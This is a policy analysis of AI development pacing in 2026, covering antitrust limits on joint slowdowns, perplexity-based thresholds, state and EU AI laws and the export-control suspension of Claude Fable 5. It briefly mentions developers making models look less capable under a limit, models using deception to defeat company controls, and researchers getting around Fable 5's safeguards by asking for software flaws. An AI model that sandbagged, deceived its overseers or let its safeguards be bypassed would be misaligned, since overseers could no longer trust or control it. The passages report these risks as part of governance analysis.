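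Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 exposed it to lawsuits over some of its safety promises, though it did not let shareholders decide whether the company kept them. If Anthropic told investors it was following its safety policy while secretly breaking it, they could sue for their losses when the truth came out. The company could avoid that liability by announcing a weaker policy first.

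## May competing developers agree to slow down together?

Anthropic and OpenAI made their safety promises depend partly on what their rivals do, because a company that stops alone may lose business to the others. An agreement to stop together would prevent most of that loss, but it could be illegal because competitors would be agreeing to withhold a better product from their customers.

A joint slowdown can be profitable even if it does nothing for safety. Suppose three developers each spend $2 billion on a new model every six months, mainly to avoid losing customers to one another. If they agree to release only one model a year, each saves $2 billion a year and keeps its customers, who must use older models for longer. Members of an ordinary cartel also gain at their customers' expense, by agreeing to produce less and charge more. Because the developers would save the money whether or not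 they spent the extra time on safety, a regulator can't judge their motives from the slowdown alone.

### What US law forbids

Antitrust law protects competition between companies. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits those that unreasonably restrain trade. It does not stop a company from slowing down on its own. Courts treat agreements in three main ways:

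- **Condemned outright.** Courts do not examine the actual effects of agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or simply limit output. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement of this kind.
- **Judged by their effects.** For most other agreements, courts weigh the harm to competition against the benefits to competition.
- **Part of a lawful collaboration.** Two companies that build a safety tool together may need to restrict how each uses the other's secrets. If the restriction is reasonably necessary for the project, courts judge it by its effects too.

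Even when courts look at effects, they may refuse to consider whether slower AI progress would prevent a disaster. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected the defence that competition itself was harmful. An antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this decision may prevent courts from weighing AI safety against lost competition. Developers would have a better chance if they could show that their agreement improved competition, for instance by giving customers test results they could compare.

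No court has ruled on an agreement between AI developers to slow down, but these principles suggest how judges might treat four possible agreements:

| Agreement | Likely treatment | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Share data about vulnerabilities | Usually lawful | The companies also share prices or release plans |
| Use common safety tests | Usually lawful, judged by effects | The tests shut out smaller rivals |
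| Stop at a capability threshold until safeguards are ready | Uncertain | Whether each company may continue once its own safeguards are ready |
| Release new models on a common date | Probably condemned outright | The date is a necessary part of a genuine joint project |

The details of a capability threshold affect safety as well as legality. Suppose one developer needs one month to prepare its safeguards and its rival needs six. If each may continue when it is ready, the faster one gains five months, so both have a reason to invest in safeguards. If both must wait for the slower one, that incentive disappears, and the agreement looks more like a limit on output.

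### The dispute in autumn 2026

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that developers in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits to development, which could cover the computing power used for training or the use of AI to build better AI. He wanted the government to mediate or to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed federal safety requirements but said that developers could start work without waiting for an exemption or a new law.

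Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption, one that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Permission to discuss safety would not let developers agree to delay their models.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, suspected established companies of trying to keep competitors out. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, in a remark quoted by the legal site Mondaq. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, also raised the charge of a cartel.

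A company could sincerely ask for both regulation and an exemption, because it might want a law that binds everyone and permission to make an agreement until that law exists. But Ferguson's concern is reasonable, because the largest developers could agree on limits that suit their own models, or on safeguards that smaller companies can't afford.

Two former officials who had strictly enforced antitrust law also opposed an exemption. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing law could already deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that companies could make safe products without coordinating and that legitimate collaboration on safety was already legal. Sharing tests and warnings about vulnerabilities is largely legal, but that doesn't help a developer that believes the whole industry is moving too fast.

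Stanley Woodward, who was running the Antitrust Division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, and the department considered issuing guidance. He pointed to a 2014 statement in which the two agencies said companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq notes that this statement does not settle whether rivals may coordinate release dates or the pace of development.

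Most of the experts in the Chamber of Commerce survey also preferred guidance to an exemption. Several worried that Congress would write a rule that soon became outdated or protected the wrong conduct. Guidance is easier for the agencies to correct but also easier for them to withdraw, so developers could rely on it less when planning a long slowdown.

On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. They seek to represent paying subscribers nationwide. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own. Their evidence includes the public replies to Amodei's essay and the July statement by AI company employees. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI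 and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that the subscribers do not object to companies asking the government for regulation.

These public statements seem to be weak evidence of an agreement, because executives can agree that the industry should slow down without promising to delay anything. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Anthropic said in its prospectus that its call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". This disclaimer should help Anthropic in court, though it makes the call less reassuring as a safety promise.

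The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something. In a separate case, a judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search agreements had held back innovation, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The consumers had no evidence that better search products would otherwise have been available. AI subscribers may have a similar problem, although a company's records of a finished but postponed model could provide that evidence.

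Public reports up to early December mention no ruling in the subscribers' case and no exemption. The Justice Department published AI guidance on 3 December, which STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes as advice to prosecutors on judging companies' internal controls. The guidance does not establish what rivals may agree to.

### What protection already exists?

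The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research, production and standard-setting. Courts must judge covered projects by their effects on competition and cannot treat them as automatically illegal. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC in time, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages instead of the triple damages antitrust law normally allows.

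This could help developers that want to build a monitoring tool together. But the Act generally does not cover agreements that restrict the partners' other research or their sales of products made outside the project, so it probably would not cover a promise to postpone their own training runs or releases. Standards organisations can also get protection, but it does not extend to the companies taking part.

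Developers can also describe a proposed agreement to the Justice Department and request a business-review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the agreement. A favorable letter makes a lawsuit by the department less likely, but the department can change its mind. The letter also does not bind private plaintiffs, state governments or courts, although judges may find its reasoning persuasive.

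A US letter or exemption would not protect a company from competition law elsewhere, as European car makers' experience suggests. In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over technology that cleans diesel exhaust. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel.

The technology injected a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove harmful nitrogen oxides. Over about five years, the companies discussed how large to make the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. The Commission found they had reassured one another that none would clean its exhaust better than the law required, though they had the technology to do so.

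Engineers had done much of this in technical meetings, without fixing prices, and the Commission still treated it as a cartel. It accepted some of the cooperation, including work on a standard opening for filling the tank. AI developers could reduce the risk of a similar finding by making any common safeguard a minimum that each company remains free to exceed. A limit on the speed of research would be harder to defend because it would restrict one of the main ways in which AI companies compete.

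### OpenAI's proposal for a shared limit

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a common measure for setting such limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Its perplexity is low if it usually gives the correct token a high probability.

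Suppose a model gives the two correct tokens in a very short text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. Multiplied together, these make 1/16. The perplexity is the square root of 16, or 4, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens each time. A better model that gives both tokens a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. For a text of *n* tokens, OpenAI reports the logarithm:

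**log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n***

Here each *p* is the probability the model gave to a correct token. The two models in the example score about 1.39 and 0.69.

OpenAI published scores for its own models, which Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Strong cyberattack and mathematical abilities appeared in models scoring below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects more major abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

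He wants developers to agree not to pass a certain score until they can monitor models better. One possible milestone is a successor to the tools that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He fears AI could help discover much better training methods as early as 2027, before safety research is ready.

A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a series of such thresholds. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each one, and the first would depend on whether people could still monitor the models. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that the company did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

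Scores from different laboratories are hard to compare because developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of their probabilities add up to 800 for each. If one model divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their scores per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing each model's total by the number of bytes, the units computers use to store text, would give both the same score.

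A model's perplexity score also depends on the test text. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI's test data came from its own internal code. A rival trained on similar code might score better than an equally capable model trained on other material. If developers could see the test, they could train on it and score well without becoming more capable. Under a limit, they would instead be tempted to make a model look less capable than it was. An independent evaluator could keep the test secret and run it inside each company.

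Microsoft has shown that different developers' models can be compared directly. It tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, dividing the text in the same way, and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol base model. But Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, acknowledged that its access to OpenAI's test was a special case. Anthropic had not published comparable scores by late November. thezvi suggests that securities law may have made publishing them risky so soon after Anthropic's share sale.

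A bigger weakness is that perplexity measures only the pretrained model. Developers can then make that model far more capable by teaching it to reason at length, without improving its perplexity score. By thezvi's reading of OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although they were released almost three years apart.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Open-weight models with the same perplexity improved about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. At that rate, a year's progress would take almost two years. The estimate may not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, and developers facing a limit would probably put more effort into the methods it did not restrict. Perplexity could still be a useful early warning, but a limit based on it alone would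 be easy to get around.

### Would an exemption be enough?

Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to a common limit on training or release, the kind of agreement that would slow the race most. Even developers that trusted one another might avoid such an agreement for fear of private lawsuits. An exemption could make it legal and perhaps allow them to sue a member that broke it.

But antitrust law does not explain why developers have done so little of what it already allows. Each developer can, on its own, admit embedded evaluators, publish comparable scores and slow down. The antitrust lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers also have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests.

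Distrust and lack of verification are larger obstacles to a joint slowdown than antitrust law. Even if Congress granted a full antitrust exemption, OpenAI and its rivals would have to agree on a limit and find a way to detect cheating. Detection seems to matter because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a hidden lead can make breaking an agreement worthwhile. Any developer could also refuse to join.

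Antitrust law can make it harder to verify that developers are keeping to an agreed limit, because rivals may need to know about one another's capabilities and training plans, which their lawyers will tell them not to discuss. Evaluators embedded in each company could instead report only whether it had kept to the limit. Developers could submit such a plan for a business-review letter without waiting for Congress, although the limit itself might still be illegal.

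## What can the laws now in force compel?

A law that binds every developer can lower the cost of waiting without the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same rule haven't agreed with one another to slow down. But most AI laws so far don't make anyone wait.

Suppose a developer suspects that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. A duty to assess would require it to test for this, and a duty to disclose would require it to report the result. If the law also required an audit, an outsider would check whether the developer had followed the rules. The developer could do all of this and still release the model on schedule. Only a duty to withhold the model directly forces a delay, although testing takes time and a developer may prefer to fix a problem before disclosing it.

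| Law | Who has the main duties | Does internal use count? | Power to stop a model | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Developers that sell in the EU, with extra duties for the most capable models | Mostly not | European Commission, within the EU | 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
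| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Yes, for risk reports | None | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Yes, for risk reports | None on safety grounds | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yes, for risk reports | None | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |

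### What the three states require

California's *SB 53* (GovBuddy, 2025) and New York's *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) use almost the same definitions. A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* uses the same figures.

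A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it tests for and addresses catastrophic risks and how it decides whether to release a model. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments for each new model "before, or concurrently with" the release. It could therefore report an alarming result and release the model at the same time.

The duty most likely to delay a release is a developer's duty to follow its own framework. If the framework rules out releasing a model without certain safeguards, releasing it without them breaks the law. But neither state requires the framework to contain such a rule, and a developer that has one can remove it. The developer then has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. On a literal reading, it could drop the rule, release the model and explain the change four weeks later. The risk summary would make this harder to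 hide, because it must describe the steps the developer took to follow its framework.

Both states also require large developers to send them confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. A developer in California may choose another reasonable schedule by informing the state, while in New York the regulator must agree to it. Officials could learn about a dangerous model from these summaries months before its release, but they could not order the company to stop using it.

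Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but the definitions of such incidents are narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 apparently injured nobody. Under these definitions, OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if a model had used deception to defeat the company's controls and thereby materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to produce it does not count.

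The laws also leave out some possible competitors. A new company with billions from investors but little revenue could train a frontier model without publishing a safety framework, and both states' penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers. This spares small firms some expense, but the most cautious large developer may face a rival with fewer duties.

One provision in New York resembles a licence. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, and a company that fails to file pays $1,000 a day. But the statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the regulator cannot reject it on the ground that a model is dangerous. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*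 (2026), the state's Department of Financial Services has broad authority to write further rules. The Act specifically mentions more reporting and publication, so this authority probably does not extend to blocking models.

Illinois adds an annual audit by an independent third party, who checks whether the developer has complied with the law and has adequate internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). That should make it harder for a company to publish a framework and ignore it. But an auditor could find that a company had fully complied with a weak framework. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists audits, reports, fees and penalties among the law's provisions, but no power to stop a release. The bill passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, so requiring audits is evidently less contentious than requiring delay.

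### Bans on release that did not survive

In 2024, California came close to requiring developers to withhold dangerous models. Its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million and took over 10^26 operations to train. A developer could not have released such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer also could not have used the model internally for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance, so it could not have used a dangerous model to build its successor.

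The bill also had larger penalties for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A court could have fined the developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the first fine could have reached $100 million. The court could also have ordered the developer to stop.

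Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. Another weakness was that the developer would have made the initial judgement about whether a risk was unreasonable. A confident company could have released a model that a cautious one would have held back, and the state would have had to prove its case in court afterwards. An April draft of the bill, California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have created a state division to review developers' annual certifications, but not to approve models.

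New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025 in its original RAISE Act, which prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the Act in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments replaced the entire article and left out the ban. They also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

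Lawmakers in California and New York also dropped audit requirements, keeping the duties that cost developers least. California State Assembly analysts described a draft of SB 53 that would have required audits from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, but the final law has no such requirement. New York dropped its audit requirement too, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

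Another California bill, SB 813, offered developers a reward instead. As introduced in 2025, it would give developers some protection against damages claims if they applied to a private body and were certified. A developer that wanted to release early could choose not to apply.

### Europe can take a model off the market

The EU AI Act goes further than the state laws because the European Commission can act against a particular model. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but does not need the Commission's approval to release it.

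If the Commission later considers it necessary, it can request that the developer restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may first discuss the problem with the developer and accept a binding commitment to fix it. The delay could therefore last days or weeks if the developer cooperates, and much longer if it can't solve the problem.

The Act does not cover most internal use. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though the risk duties may still apply to the development of a model that the company intends to sell. A company that uses its strongest model only for internal research would probably not have to answer to the Commission for it.

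The EU has also delayed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems. An amending law moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported in July 2026. These duties cover uses such as hiring, credit decisions and medical devices, and are separate from the rules for general-purpose models. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the duties would have begun. Companies that had already paid to comply gained nothing from being early, which gives them a reason to prepare later next time.

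### What is a fine worth against a month's lead?

An EU fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days' revenue (0.03 × 365). Whether that deters an early release depends on the extra profit the release would bring. If, hypothetically, launching a month early raised a developer's sales by 20% during that month, and half of the additional revenue was profit, the developer would gain 10% of a month's revenue, or about three days' worth. A fine of 11 days' revenue would outweigh this gain if the developer were certain to be fined.

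The fine isn't certain, so on these assumptions an early release is profitable if the chance of receiving the maximum fine is below about 28%. It is also profitable if customers stay and the same monthly gain continues for four months.

Fast growth weakens the fine further, because the limit depends on turnover in the preceding financial year. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, according to MarketBeat, so a fine in 2026 could not exceed $138 million. In the third quarter of 2026, its sales averaged about $5.7 billion a month. If a month's lead were worth 10% of those monthly sales, the company would gain about $570 million, about four times the maximum fine. A fine in 2027 could reach almost $1.6 billion if 2026 revenue matches the $53 billion forecast reported by Mint.

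The power to restrict sales matters more than the fine, even though it may cost the developer less at first. If Europe provided a fifth of the extra profit in this example, losing that share would cost the developer only about $110 million a month. But a developer that valued its lead at $5 billion could pay the $1.6 billion fine and keep selling the unsafe model. A restriction removes the reward for early release in Europe and protects people there while the developer finishes its safeguards. The loss also grows every month until the developer fixes the problem, which gives it a reason to work quickly.

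This power has two limits. The developer can go on selling the model outside the EU and may keep most of its lead. If it ignores the Commission's request, the Act's penalty is again a fine of up to 3% of turnover. Ignoring the request would still be risky, because European businesses would hesitate to build products on a model that a regulator wanted withdrawn.

The state penalties are tiny by comparison. California's maximum of $1 million per violation equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's sales at the third-quarter rate. To cancel the $570 million gain in the example, the state would need to prove 570 separate violations. The law doesn't say exactly how to count violations, so a prosecutor might find several in one release, but is unlikely to find hundreds.

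Even a company with revenue of $500 million a year would gain about $4.2 million from the same month's lead, more than four times California's maximum fine for one violation. Losing one day of the new model's extra profit would cost Anthropic about $19 million, more than six times New York's maximum fine for a repeated violation. A short ban on sales would therefore influence a large developer more than any of these fines.

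The fines may still persuade companies to do things that take little time, such as publishing a report. Refusing to publish would bring bad publicity and a lawsuit from the state, and a false report could also cause trouble with investors. The penalties seem to be enough to make companies disclose what they know, but not enough to make them give up a lead over competitors.

### Enforcement and the threat of federal override

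The American laws have had little time to work. By December 2026, California's had been in force for 11 months, and New York's and Illinois's had not yet taken effect. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, but developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

An early dispute under California's SB 53 concerned the wording of a company's own rules. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as having "High" cyberattack ability, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards to prevent the model from acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work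 autonomously over long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

The group could not take this argument to court under SB 53, because only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty. New York and Illinois don't let private citizens sue under their laws either, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms this for Illinois. Outsiders will not learn much from the official record of incidents, because California's first annual report, due from January 2027, must combine the incidents and leave out the companies' names.

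The federal government may also override these laws. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. The order could not itself cancel a state law. That would take an act of Congress, a valid federal rule or a court ruling. New York still amended its law in March 2026, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

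The voluntary White House Accord doesn't override state laws either. SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. California and New York can also accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule, so a national law need not make developers report twice. But a developer that expects Congress to remove the state rules has a reason to postpone expensive preparations for them. If Congress removed those rules without replacing them, even the duty to disclose internal risks would end.

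### Who stopped Claude Fable 5?

The longest delay a government imposed on a frontier model in 2026 came from export controls rather than an AI safety law. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It had the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but stronger safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic deny both models to all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic's own employees.

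Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately. The department let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says this was the first known time the United States had applied export controls to a particular frontier model.

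The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it now needs a licence to export something. These letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires, as Lawfare explains. The department has often used them to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of the order to Anthropic unprecedented.

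The letter's legal basis is doubtful. According to *Is Access to Fable an Export?* in the Harvard Law Review, the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country. It also cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technology. The harder question is whether a company exports a model when a foreigner sends the model a question and receives an answer.

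Under the export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, but only if the company releases the technology itself, such as source code. Users of Fable 5 never see its code or weights, and the Commerce Department has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers to many questions. The Harvard essay argues that this reply is unconvincing, because someone can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat sharing the program with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

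The government has a stronger case for employees who can access the weights, because the weights are the model itself. The order's legal basis was therefore strongest for internal use, which most AI laws don't cover. Lawfare considered the overall legal framework at least plausible on its face. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the department lifted it a week later.

The safety case was also weak, at least on the evidence Anthropic has published. Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards by asking it to find flaws in software, and in one case the model produced code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it also wrote that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI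 Standards and Innovation considered both its old and its new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

That fits poorly with the official explanation. S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export controls, told lawmakers the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and said the same centre does such assessments. The government may have had evidence it could not publish, but without that evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the 18 days prevented any harm.

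Anthropic used the suspension to train a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. *AI #173* had argued at the time that nobody could fix the problem without removing much of the model's ability to write code, because finding a flaw is part of repairing it. The result suggests this was too pessimistic about one technique, but Anthropic acknowledged that the filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

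The suspension showed other developers that the government could remove a product from the market within hours, which is a much larger threat than a state fine. But the threat doesn't give them a clear reason to invest in safety, because they can't know in advance which weakness will lead to an order. Anthropic had tested Fable 5's safeguards with the government before the launch, and the model was still suspended three days after release.

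A company may be safer if it keeps officials satisfied. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. After the suspension, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to provide staff to help test them. According to DW, the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Such a request is harder to refuse once a company has seen what happened to Anthropic.

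Anthropic agreed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the order, that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but objected that any such block should come through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

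## What happened in other industries that were made to wait?

The US government kept Claude Fable 5 off the market for 18 days with export controls that nobody had designed for that purpose. Governments have had laws to block unsafe medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants for decades. In the 1970s, biologists paused some of their own research without any law requiring it. These cases give some idea of when companies and researchers will accept a delay, and who pays for it.

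### Medicines

Before 1962, a company that wanted to sell a new drug in the United States had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug was safe. The agency had at most 180 days to object. If it did nothing, the company could start selling.

The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 removed this deadline. From then on, a drug stayed off the market while the FDA was deciding, instead of going on sale if the agency took too long. Companies also had to prove that a drug was effective, meaning it did what the manufacturer claimed, and the FDA could stop or change trials on people.

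Congress acted after thalidomide caused birth defects in Europe, although the FDA had already kept the drug off the American market under the old law.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how far the new law reduced the number of new drugs. The number of new chemical entities, drugs with a formula that nobody had sold before, fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. Peltzman used the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors to predict that companies would have introduced about 41 a year without the law, and he attributed the entire difference to the law.

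He concluded that patients were worse off, as if their drug purchases had been taxed at 5% to 10%. They lost $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from useful drugs that never appeared. On his most generous assumptions, they saved $100 million to $150 million by not buying ineffective ones, and he thought the true saving was less than half of that.

Some of his evidence suggests that the law did keep out bad drugs. Using American Medical Association reviews, he classified 8 of 80 new drugs from 1960–62 as ineffective or unproven, compared with 2 of 94 from 1964–70. He gave this little weight because his test of the reviews fell just short of statistical significance. His main estimate also leaves out unusually dangerous drugs, though he reported that a separate analysis of them made the law look worse.

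Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas objected in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that Peltzman's method attributes to regulation any fall in new drugs that demand can't explain. Researchers might have already made the easier discoveries. Thalidomide might have made doctors and companies more cautious even without a new law, and better science might have made safety tests more expensive.

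To estimate the effect of American drug regulation, Grabowski and his colleagues compared the United States with Britain. Thalidomide had affected Britain directly and its companies had access to the same science, but Britain did not require proof that new drugs were effective until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell by about five-sixths in the United States and two-thirds in Britain. The researchers estimated that American regulation had multiplied the cost of each new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, accounting for more than a third of the total increase.

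This estimate seems more reliable than Peltzman's because it allows for other causes. It may be too low, since it attributes none of Britain's decline to Britain's milder 1963 rules.

Drug companies may not have paid much of this cost. Peltzman reported that the law hurt their customers but not them, which fits the idea that waiting costs a firm less when its rivals must wait too. But smaller companies may have suffered, because Grabowski and Vernon found in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational firms.

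### Paying for a faster decision

Some of the delay came from the FDA's own reviews. The average approval time rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967, according to rough figures from Grabowski and his colleagues. In 1992, Congress allowed the agency to charge drug companies fees to pay for application reviews.

According to GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), a report by congressional auditors, the FDA increased its reviewing staff by about 77%. The median approval time for standard drugs, those with no clear advantage over existing ones, fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

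Researchers disagree about how much the fees shortened drug approval times. *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, by Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, attributed about two-thirds of the fall in approval times between 1991 and 2002 to the fee programme. But Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003) describes a study of 843 drugs that found no effect.

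Faster reviews might also have let more dangerous drugs through. GAO found that the share of drugs withdrawn for safety reasons was 3.10% in the eight years before the fees and 3.47% in the eight years after. The FDA replied that this was no real increase, and with so few withdrawals it is hard to be sure. Pharma Manufacturing's *Study suggests that PDUFA's expedited process encourages approval of dangerous drugs* reports a later comparison in which drugs released after 1992 were more likely to be withdrawn or to carry the FDA's most serious warning.

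Even so, the faster reviews probably did more good than harm. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* that faster reviews brought health benefits worth 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while the drugs that companies later withdrew caused the loss of at most about 56,000. A regulator with too few staff can therefore impose a delay that harms patients and does little to protect them.

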